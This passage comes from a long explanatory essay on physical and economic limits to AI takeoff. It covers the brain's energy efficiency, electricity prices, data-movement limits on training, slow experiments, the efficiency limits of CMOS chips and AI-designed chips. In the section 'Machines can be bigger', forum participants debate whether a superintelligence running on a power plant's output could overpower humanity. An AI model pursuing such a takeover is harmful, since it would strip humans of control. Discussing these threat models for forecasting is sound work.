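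The dispute matters more for machines than for brains, because an axon works much more like Cannell's row of copying devices than like a metal wire. Ion channels along its length regenerate the signal as it travels. The brain may well be near the limit for fibres that work this way, but an engineer can use metal, which can in principle carry the same bits for far less energy.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (July 2023), Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes of $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes for new technical arguments. He left readers to decide who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but now thought the wire model "likely invalid".

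### What a synapse does

Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection in the prize thread. A neuron has to pump ions, and to pass on one signal, a synapse also releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and then takes them back up. Each of these steps is irreversible, and he couldn't see how such a process could come anywhere near the thermodynamic limit.

Cannell answered that, besides sending a single bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies incoming signals by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same work.

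The number of particles depends heavily on the precision Cannell assumes. He cites measurements of about 5 bits in one part of the brain, which would require only about 1,000 particles by the same square rule. He chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits while learning, and partly because the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, includes a "limit method" that uses the brain's energy budget to set an upper bound on its computing. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP a computer would need to match it, the computer would need at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to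 be enough, and Forethought uses the same figure.

With 10¹⁵ operations a second, the distance between the brain and its limit depends on the least energy that one operation could take:

| Assumed minimum for one operation | Power needed | How far a 20-watt brain is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bit erasures at the Landauer limit | 0.00003 watts | about 700,000 times |
| 1,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts (5-bit analog) | 0.016 watts | about 1,250 times |
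| 500 logic gates at 1 electronvolt, ignoring wires | 0.08 watts | about 250 times |
| 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts (8-bit analog) | 1.6 watts | about 12 times |

Yudkowsky's half a million and Cannell's factor of ten therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Forethought's optimistic count for an 8-bit operation is ten erasures. Cannell's figure is reasonable for a device that works the way a synapse does. The estimate of 500 gates is for multiplication alone, and on Cannell's model wires could raise it about tenfold, bringing it close to his figure. But the wire model is the part of his case that the critics weakened most.

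Carlsmith didn't treat his limit as a proof. A computation can take many steps and still erase very little, so counting erasures doesn't strictly bound the amount of computation. He discussed this with several experts, including Frank and the physicists David Wolpert and Jess Riedel. Wolpert thought a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project. Riedel pointed to the nerves that tell a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the few bits in the message require. Frank saw no sign that biology was attempting anything like reversible computing. Many of the experts, though not all, were confident that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP per second than the limit allows. Cannell criticized the report for leaving out the energy of wires and for misjudging the limits of analog computation.

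A participant in the prize thread argued that imitating every synapse may take much more computing than thinking as well as a person does. Similarly, simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but nobody would conclude that the gas performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of useful computing. Better measurements of synapses wouldn't solve this problem. Cannell regarded it as a question about software, separate from the efficiency of the hardware. The distinction is fair, but it means that his physics can't show how much computing intelligence requires.

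### Machines can be bigger

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, a machine need not run on 20 watts or fit inside a skull. The food our ancestors could find limited the brain's energy use, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but a data centre faces neither constraint. One commenter compared birds with jet aircraft, noting that a bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet is faster and carries passengers.

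Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted the debate, raised the objection with Cannell in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, and that the output of a single power plant would probably be enough for it to overpower humanity. Byrnes added that even if a machine as capable as a person used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage.

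Cannell replied that he estimated a one-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs, but Nvidia was then making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year, or a few hundred thousand by his later count. To supply the data centre, Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold, and TSMC, which manufactures its chips, would have to double in size. The project would probably cost more than $100 billion. He expected it to produce something like a GPT-5, and didn't believe that even 100,000 copies of such a model could easily overpower humanity.

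Another commenter argued that very large brains would be harder to build than Habryka supposed. Under the scaling laws for language models, a model with ten times as many parameters should also train on about ten times as much data, so training it takes about a hundred times as much compute. If a human-level model took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, one 10,000 times larger would take about 10³⁶. This is a serious obstacle to building a single enormous mind, but people could still run many copies of a smaller one, since the copies need no further training.

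Cannell conceded that brute force can partly overcome inefficiency and that energy isn't an especially tight constraint on the first human-level AI, though he thought it would be for superintelligence. He said the bottleneck for the time being was the supply of GPUs. He calculated that if each AI needed a kilowatt, the world's entire energy output could run a few billion of them at human speed, or millions that think a thousand times faster. He agreed, when asked, that this would change the world completely.

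Speed raises the same issue. *Brain Efficiency* explains the brain's slowness as a way of saving energy. An equally efficient artificial brain running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts, and Cannell calculated that its surface would be hotter than the sun's. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that this calculation assumes an object that can cool only by radiating heat into empty space, whereas brains and chips lose heat to blood, water or air. Cannell agreed that he should have specified an uncooled surface. If the heat can be removed, his figure looks rather alarming, because by his own estimate a hundredth of the output of his one-gigawatt power plant would run a mind a million times faster than a person's. The hardware for this doesn't exist because nobody knows how to build it.

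Cannell mainly rejects a takeoff within days or weeks, in which one AI rewrites its own code, designs far better hardware and leaves everyone else behind. He expects a slow takeoff that transforms the world just as much, with fairly smooth growth leading to a technological singularity in about 2048. The brain's efficiency supports this forecast only if AI can't quickly obtain more chips or make much better use of the ones it has.

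### Training compute since 2023

Cannell also made predictions about training that one can now check. In 2023 he wrote that human-level AI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, and that superintelligence would need far more. Earlier, in *Brain Efficiency*, he had suggested that rough parity with humans would take a model with a little over 10¹⁴ parameters and a dataset of similar size. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or three thousand times as much as GPT-4.

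The lower prediction has held up better. GPT-6 Astra probably took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about fifty times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most five times as much as GPT-4. Whether such models count as human-level depends on the definition, but a model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems is at least close. If they count, Cannell was right to within one or two orders of magnitude.

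He was too cautious about hardware. In 2023 he doubted that Nvidia could quickly increase its output of high-end chips even tenfold. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is more than his first estimate of Nvidia's annual output. Each is about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the A100, which Nvidia was replacing when he wrote. The cluster was therefore equivalent to at least 800,000 A100s, close to the million GPUs that he had said nobody could yet supply. But building the factories and data centres took more than three years, which is closer to the smooth growth he predicted than to a sudden leap.

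Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile with Cannell's expectation that better algorithms and data would bring only limited gains. Its models can do work that was far beyond GPT-4, and a fivefold increase in compute is unlikely to explain much of that. Some of the improvement may have come from training on the output of larger models, whose compute the figures may not include, but most of it probably came from better algorithms and data. Those gains did not require more energy-efficient chips, so a takeoff driven by software could continue even if chips were already as efficient as the brain.

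## The view that engineering, money and experiments set the pace

Cannell conceded that Nvidia's inability to make enough GPUs constrained AI more than energy did in 2023. Some people think other constraints will continue to matter more than energy throughout a takeoff. On this view, it hardly matters how far computers are from the Landauer limit. Progress will depend on what computing costs, how many chips can work on one model at once and how long it takes to test new technology.

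### The price of electricity

A buyer of computing pays for chips and then for the electricity to run them. Better factories can make chips cheaper, but even a free chip would need power. The least that an operation can cost is therefore

price per operation = price of energy ÷ FLOP per joule

In 2023, Ho and colleagues compared the price of a chip with the cost of the electricity to run it. An H100 sold for about $30,000, drew 700 watts and would probably stay useful for about five years. Running it continuously for that long would take about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid, the electricity would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip.

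The proportion was much the same in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101. What a Gigawatt of Data Center Buys*, gives a price of $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre, which allows the same calculation on a larger scale:

| | One H100, 2023 | One gigawatt of data centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $50 billion |
| Electricity for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3,000 | $4.4 billion |
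| Electricity as a share of purchase price | 10% | 9% |

The match is rough because the 2023 price is for the chip alone. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity's share of the 2026 bill would be 13%. At 10 cents, hardware would have to become about eleven times cheaper before electricity made up half the bill.

That may be less remote than it sounds, because Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make. Ho and colleagues noted that powering such hardware was already beginning to cost about as much as manufacturing it, before the producer's markup. If competition or AI-run factories pushed prices towards manufacturing cost, electricity would become a main expense. After that, an operation could get much cheaper only if chips became more efficient or power became cheaper.

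The minimum is very low, though. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for an H100 to perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations on 16-bit numbers. A developer with $100 billion could buy the electricity for 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about five thousand times what GPT-6 Astra took to train. That much electricity is roughly a quarter of what the United States uses in a year, so the supply would probably run short before the price became prohibitive. If chips became 200 times more efficient, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of what conventional technology allows, the same money would buy the electricity for 10³³ FLOP.

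Better algorithms need fewer operations per task, so a minimum energy per operation does not set a minimum energy per task. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) summarizes Epoch AI research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology ever has.

The price of energy could also fall. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a minimal solar power system that Damon Binder designed for an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that it could double in size on a timescale of weeks. The robots it assumes don't exist yet, but robots that could make chips nearly free could probably do the same for solar panels. The price argument is therefore strongest for a takeoff in which chips become cheap long before energy does.

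### Moving data between chips

A language model learns in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how much to change each weight, and update the model. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps must run in order. To fit a larger training run into the same time, a developer has to divide each step among more chips, and those chips have to exchange results.

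Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* how far this can go for a three-month run. Few runs last longer than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end. Epoch AI found elsewhere that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers will therefore need even more chips once runs stop getting longer.

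Developers can divide the text in a batch, the layers of the model or the large matrices within each layer among chips. In models made of many specialized parts, they can also put different parts on different chips. The largest runs combine all these methods, but each method makes the pieces of work smaller. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about d³ multiplications but moves only about 3d² numbers, so smaller matrices require moving more data per multiplication. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one such number to or from its memory, so it is idle part of the time if the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. Connections between chips are slower than a chip's own memory, so exchanging results adds to the delay.

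Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's best guess is that H100s can train a model efficiently up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, each chip achieves less than 80% of what it could sustain on its own. A developer could still go further by buying more chips and using them less efficiently. Newer chips don't necessarily raise the threshold. It was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved more in arithmetic speed than in the speed of its connections.

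Delay sets a harder limit. Suppose a model has N parameters and, by a common rule, trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, training takes 20N/B steps. In each step the data pass forwards and backwards through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If the chips need a time t to exchange results after every multiplication, one step takes at least 4Lt, and so

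shortest possible training time = 80 × N × L × t ÷ B

The number of chips doesn't appear in this formula, so buying more of them cannot shorten the time. Epoch AI assumes 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for nearly two billion steps. On these assumptions, the largest run that could finish in three months would train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

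Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could shorten the delay about tenfold at most with connections similar to today's. Light travels only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, and a large cluster can easily be wider than that. The limit is therefore partly physical, though it comes from the speed of light rather than heat.

Better hardware or larger batches would raise the threshold for efficient training:

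| What changes, for a three-month run on H100s | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast connections between all chips, as within a group of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batch size grows roughly as the fourth root of training compute | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Batch size grows as the cube root of training compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

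Batch size matters because larger batches mean fewer steps. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. More text makes the estimate more accurate, which allows a larger step, but beyond a certain size (the critical batch size) the extra text adds little. Better models can use larger batches, because it takes more text to reveal the errors they still make. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. Zhang and colleagues, who published measurements a few days before Epoch AI's article, found growth close to the fourth root, and an earlier study by the Chinese company DeepSeek found the cube root. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the cube root rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more text than the usual rule recommends. But replacing the sixth root with the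 cube root moves the threshold by five orders of magnitude, so 2 × 10²⁸ is far from a firm limit.

No known training run has been large enough to test it. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, about a twentieth of the threshold. In 2024, Epoch AI put the largest known run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected developers to reach the threshold in about three years. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of fivefold growth a year, they would reach it in the second half of 2028. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also predicts a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, but calculates that it would have less than a quarter of the training data it needed. The threshold may also have moved by then, because Nvidia's Blackwell systems join 72 chips with the kind of fast connections that joined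 only eight H100s.

Power could run short at about the same scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers may run out of money earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that renting enough H100s for 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 prices. Renting one H100 cost $3.50 an hour, about fifty times the cost of its electricity.

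Developers have also had reasons to keep their largest runs smaller than they could afford. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a long run. It finds out by running experiments. OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

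The three-month assumption matters more for a fast takeoff than any of this. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available. If developers wanted a new model every week instead of every three months, the largest efficient run would fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a week would take about 200,000 of the chips that trained Astra, perhaps twice as many as OpenAI used. If developers wanted a new model every day, the largest efficient run would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

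By the same formula, developers could efficiently repeat a run as large as Astra's about every three weeks. To produce a new generation of AI every week or every day, they would need more efficient algorithms, or they would have to start each model from the weights of the last. The limit applies only to a single training run. Thousands of copies of a finished model, or thousands of small experiments, can run at once with little data passing between them.

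### Slow experiments

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI starts from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would invent things like molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AI far better very quickly, but is less sure that new physical technology would follow in a couple of years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which varies greatly (a nuclear weapon is much harder than an axe) and which hardly anyone has tried to work out.

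Experiments are an obvious reason why it might take longer. Cells take days to grow, a new chip takes months to pass through a factory, and a test of whether a material lasts ten years may take nearly as long if nothing can safely speed up the ageing. In simplified form,

development time = thinking time ÷ speed of thought + rounds of experiments × time per round

Suppose researchers spend ten years on a project, five thinking and five running ten six-month rounds of experiments. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, it takes 18 days, but the project still takes just over five years, and even infinitely fast thinking would not bring the total below five.

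The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the project would still need ten rounds. An AI that reasons better could choose more informative experiments and skip those whose results it can predict. If it needed only three rounds, the project would take a little over eighteen months. The AI could also run many experiments at once instead of waiting for each result.

One of Epoch AI's own examples shows how much reasoning can achieve. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

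final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A craft must travel at about 8 kilometres per second to stay in orbit. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. If we ignore air resistance and gravity, a rocket using that fuel must start out about six times as heavy as it ends up. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, which is generous for gunpowder, it must start out about 3,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and favour liquid fuel by calculation, without launching anything.

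But the first rocket didn't reach space until 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around the world, and putting the idea into practice took about 19 years. Engineers had to run tests to learn how to build pumps and engines that didn't explode. Much of the delay also came from a lack of money and interest, so its length doesn't show how many tests a very capable AI would have needed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful predictions, and that a list of failures might look much less encouraging.

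Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of tests needed to find a working design. A test with two possible results provides at most one bit of information. If one design out of a million works, and nothing is known in advance about which, finding it takes at least 20 such tests, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Trying the designs one at a time would take about half a million tests on average. Good reasoning could in principle avoid nearly all of these tests, but real experiments can rarely rule out half the possibilities at once. The AI would need measurements that reveal more than one bit, or knowledge that rules out some designs beforehand, to use fewer than 20 tests.

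Simulation can supply such knowledge when scientists already have the equations. Engineers can calculate a satellite's orbit because they know the law of gravity. The same approach could in principle replace many experiments in chemistry, where scientists also know the equations, but solving them exactly takes enormous amounts of computing. Simulation is much less useful for predicting how a new drug will affect people over ten years, because nobody has a reliable model of the whole body.

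Epoch AI suggests weighing these considerations one technology at a time, by making explicit assumptions about the AI and its access to machines and then estimating how long development would take. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the smarter ones still might, but the debate could then focus on what extra abilities they would need.

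Binder's solar design is the only public analysis of this kind that Epoch AI knows of, and its result supports fast growth. If the system doubled every four weeks, twelve doublings would make it about 4,000 times larger in less than a year. That exceeds the 3,000-fold increase in total energy supply that Forethought thought solar power on Earth could provide. The doubling calculation leaves out the time needed to develop the robots and build the first factories, when slow experiments would matter most.

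Physical experiments would delay a software-only takeoff much less than one that depends on better chips, because software experiments consist of running programs. Those experiments would still need scarce computing time. An AI could design a new transistor in an afternoon, but it would then have to wait for a factory to make the transistor and for someone to test it. AI might therefore become far more capable than people while running on chips much like today's, years before it could greatly improve those chips.

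## How far today's chips are from the limit

From 1946 to 2000, the number of FLOP that computers performed per joule doubled about every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. The doubling time has since lengthened to about 2.7 years. GPUs working on 32-bit numbers improved at that slower pace over the 15 years to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated how much further conventional CMOS chips could go. Earlier estimates had mostly counted the energy used by transistors and neglected the wires between them, so their model adds the two:

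energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They modelled arithmetic on 4-bit numbers because they wanted an optimistic limit that would still be relevant to AI. Lower precision takes less energy, and researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks at 4 bits.

### Switches

In the model, each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because fast, reliable switching takes more energy than the minimum.

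The number of switches per operation is harder to estimate. A published design for a 4-bit multiplier needs about 368 transistors, which careful engineering might cut to 300. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors change state in each clock cycle, so the lowest plausible figure is 30 switches. The highest is 3,000, which assumes that all 300 transistors switch and that control circuits and other overheads multiply the total by ten.

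The H100 shows roughly how large these overheads are in practice. It has 80 billion transistors and performs about 540,000 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Even if only a third of the transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, each operation takes about 49,000 of them, roughly ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. Scaling this down to 4-bit numbers and assuming that a tenth of the transistors switch gives about 300 switches per operation, the middle of the model's range. The central estimate therefore doesn't require simpler circuits than today's. Most of the improvement has to come from switches and wires that use less energy.

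### Wires and voltage

A 2004 study found that wires already accounted for about half of the energy a microprocessor used for switching and sending signals. Their share has probably grown since. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but a millimetre of wire still takes about as much charge as before, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it.

| | Chips around 2023 | Range for an ideal chip |
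|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average length of a wire | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | about 300, if each switch charges one wire | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes for each volt. Capacitance per metre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expected no reduction over the following 15 years. Making a wire thinner lowers its capacitance but raises its resistance by more, so signals take longer. Better insulation could reduce capacitance about fourfold at most, and many candidate materials are too brittle to survive manufacturing. Engineers could also space the wires further apart, but this makes the chip larger. Even light travels only 16 centimetres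 during one of the H100's clock cycles, so a larger chip has to run more slowly or keep each calculation within a small area.

Shorter wires require smaller transistors. The average wire is about five times as long as the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, which is 48 nanometres in a "3-nanometre" process. The names of manufacturing processes no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip. The roadmap expected this distance between gates to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. The optimistic end of the model's range assumes 2.5 nanometres, or about the width of ten silicon atoms.

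Voltage matters most, because halving it would save three quarters of the energy in the wires. But a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, changing the voltage by 60 millivolts changes the current through an ordinary transistor by a factor of ten at most. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for switching, a transistor carries only four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. A large circuit running at that voltage would need so much error correction that it would probably lose the energy it had saved.

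Low voltage also makes a chip slower, which gives its transistors longer to leak during each operation. In one analysis of a 16-bit multiplier, total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra leakage used more energy than the lower voltage saved. According to another analysis, a practical chip needs 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to supply enough current. Ho and colleagues therefore stop at 0.1 volts, which they consider optimistic but possible.

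At the midpoints of these ranges, charging one wire takes about 130 times less energy than it did in 2023. Lower voltage accounts for a factor of eight, shorter wires for a factor of five, and lower capacitance for a factor of three. All three depend mainly on how factories make the chip, so better circuit design would do little to improve them.

### A factor of two hundred

Ho and colleagues drew many random values from each range, giving every order of magnitude equal weight, and calculated the energy efficiency each time. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers. The simplest way to multiply two numbers takes work proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation should need about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so conventional chips could become about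 207 times as efficient.

The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. In their summary, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. Their published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, contains an error, because those are the values the formula gives if the voltage isn't squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The error doesn't seem to affect the central estimate, because without the square the simulation would have given a figure lower than 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

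Even at the central estimate of the limit, chips running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP, billions of times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The model leaves out leakage, which looked like a serious problem twenty years ago. If each of the H100's transistors leaked as much as some older flat designs, the chip would lose about 520 watts even when idle. With the finned transistors that became common in the 2010s, the loss would be about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage would matter only if everything else came close to the most optimistic values.

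Memory is a bigger omission. The model counts the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and treats them as typical of the whole chip. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while fetching a single bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation. Chips reduce the memory energy per operation by using each fetched number many times. If every number served 500 operations, memory would add 0.16 picojoules to each, out of the 0.7 that an H100 uses in total. With that much reuse and no improvement in memory, even perfect arithmetic could make the whole chip only about four times more efficient. A 207-fold gain would also take large improvements in memory, or much more reuse of each number.

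Some chips could do better than the model allows, because it covers only digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, discard the energy of each switch, keep memory separate from logic and contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It excludes analog chips, optical connections, reversible logic and circuits that compute inside their own memory.

### The rest of the way to Landauer

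A limit 207 times above the H100 may seem hard to square with Forethought's estimate that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude. The two figures describe the same physics with different assumptions. Forethought allowed ten bit erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers, so the equivalent for 4-bit numbers is about five. The gap between an H100 and five erasures at the Landauer limit then breaks down as follows, using the middle of each of the model's ranges:

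| What accounts for the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Today's chips use more energy than the best conventional chip would | 207 |
| The best conventional chip also has to charge wires | 4 |
| Each switch uses about 60 times the Landauer limit, for speed and reliability | 60 |
| Each operation takes about 300 switches instead of 5 erasures | 60 |
| Total | about 3 million |

Three million is 6.5 orders of magnitude, the same as the gap Forethought calculated. (Wires double the energy at the midpoints, and averaging over such wide ranges roughly doubles it again, which gives the factor of four.) Conventional engineering can remove only the factor of 207. The other factors multiply to about 15,000, and removing them would take different kinds of hardware. For instance, getting from 300 switches down to five erasures would take a largely reversible circuit.

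### Newer chips

Newer chips have achieved part of the factor of 207 since the H100 came out in 2022. The Blackwell chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia rates them at up to 1,200 watts each. That is 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 1.5 times as many as the H100, which leaves a factor of about 140 before the limit. This improvement took a little over two years, somewhat slower than the historical trend.

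The remaining room for improvement looks larger at 4-bit precision. Blackwell chips can work directly on 4-bit numbers, at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The model's limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule is about 560 times higher. The gap is larger than at 16-bit precision because a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one in the model, but about a quarter on Blackwell. Blackwell saves less because the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, not the square of its length, and much of a chip's control circuitry uses the same energy at any precision. At both precisions, the newest chips remain two to three orders of magnitude below the estimated limit.

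OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is designed to run models, not train them. OpenAI reported that it delivered about 1.5 times the peak performance per watt of a rival system on Kimi K2.5, a large open model. Outlook Business' *OpenAI said its Jalapeno chip outperformed Nvidia’s GB300 in power efficiency* identifies the rival as Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip. The comparison used each chip's rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but never sustained more than 550 in the tests. These figures don't convert into FLOP per joule, because the speed at which a chip runs a language model depends heavily on how fast it can read the weights from memory. A chip can therefore produce more text per joule without doing arithmetic more efficiently.

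In June, IBM (2026) unveiled a "0.7-nanometre" manufacturing process that stacks transistors on top of one another and fits almost twice as many into the same area as the 2-nanometre process it unveiled in 2021. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than the older process, and the efficiency gain would mean 1.7 times as much work per joule. At the historical rate, chips would have become 3.6 times as efficient in the five years between the two announcements, so new manufacturing processes alone may not keep up the trend. IBM has built working test circuits but expects production in about five years at the earliest.

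### Chips designed by AI

In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved the circuits in the Jalapeño chip. The company began using the models on the chip early in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026). In one multiplier, their changes saved about 15% of the area and cut the delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that, overall, the models made the unit that multiplies matrices about 10% smaller and the unit for other arithmetic on lists of numbers about 13% smaller. Engineers confirmed the changes in finished chips. A smaller circuit usually needs less energy, but the percentage of energy saved could be higher or lower than the percentage of area saved.

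The models also worked on circuits that engineers had already optimized heavily, in a flagship AMD GPU. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the models improved some blocks by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Gains on a future AMD processor were below 10%. AMD had only recently sent some of the improved designs to be manufactured, so these figures were not measured on finished chips.

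OpenAI says the GPU work took less than five months instead of the usual year or so, which would make this stage of design at least 2.4 times faster. Even if all of the 14% gain went into energy efficiency and applied to the whole chip, it would equal only about six months of progress at the historical rate.

In *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the startup Architect Labs reports a much larger improvement from a more radical design, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern conventional core across 25 test programs. The company's AI agents developed the processor, called Frostbite, from scratch. An ordinary processor spends energy working out which instructions depend on one another and keeping copies of the same data consistent. Frostbite treats a program as a network of connected nodes and runs it by rewriting pairs of nodes. Pairs that are ready for rewriting never overlap, so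 the chip can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and keep data in small memories close to where it is used.

That number comes from simulation, since nobody has manufactured the chip. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the design was 6.02 times as efficient on the ten programs the agents used to tune it, and 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 they hadn't seen. The core it was compared with is also modest, similar to those that phones use for light background tasks. The agents' early work shows why simulated results need checking. The team deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long, after a first circuit design revealed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

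Architect Labs had earlier used AI to design Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. The company projects that Redwood will run at 1.75 times the speed of a small Nvidia module on about 47% less power, which would make it roughly 3.3 times as efficient. According to R&D World, this too is a pre-silicon estimate, based on measurements of the design running on a reprogrammable chip.

Frostbite's gains may not carry over to AI accelerators. It saves energy mainly by removing the machinery that ordinary processors use to find parallel work. Matrix multiplication is already highly parallel, and GPUs share their control circuits among many arithmetic units, so they have less of this machinery to remove. In the model, better design can reduce the number of switches and wires per operation from roughly 300 today to a minimum of 30, a gain of at most a factor of ten.

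### Twenty-one years, or fewer

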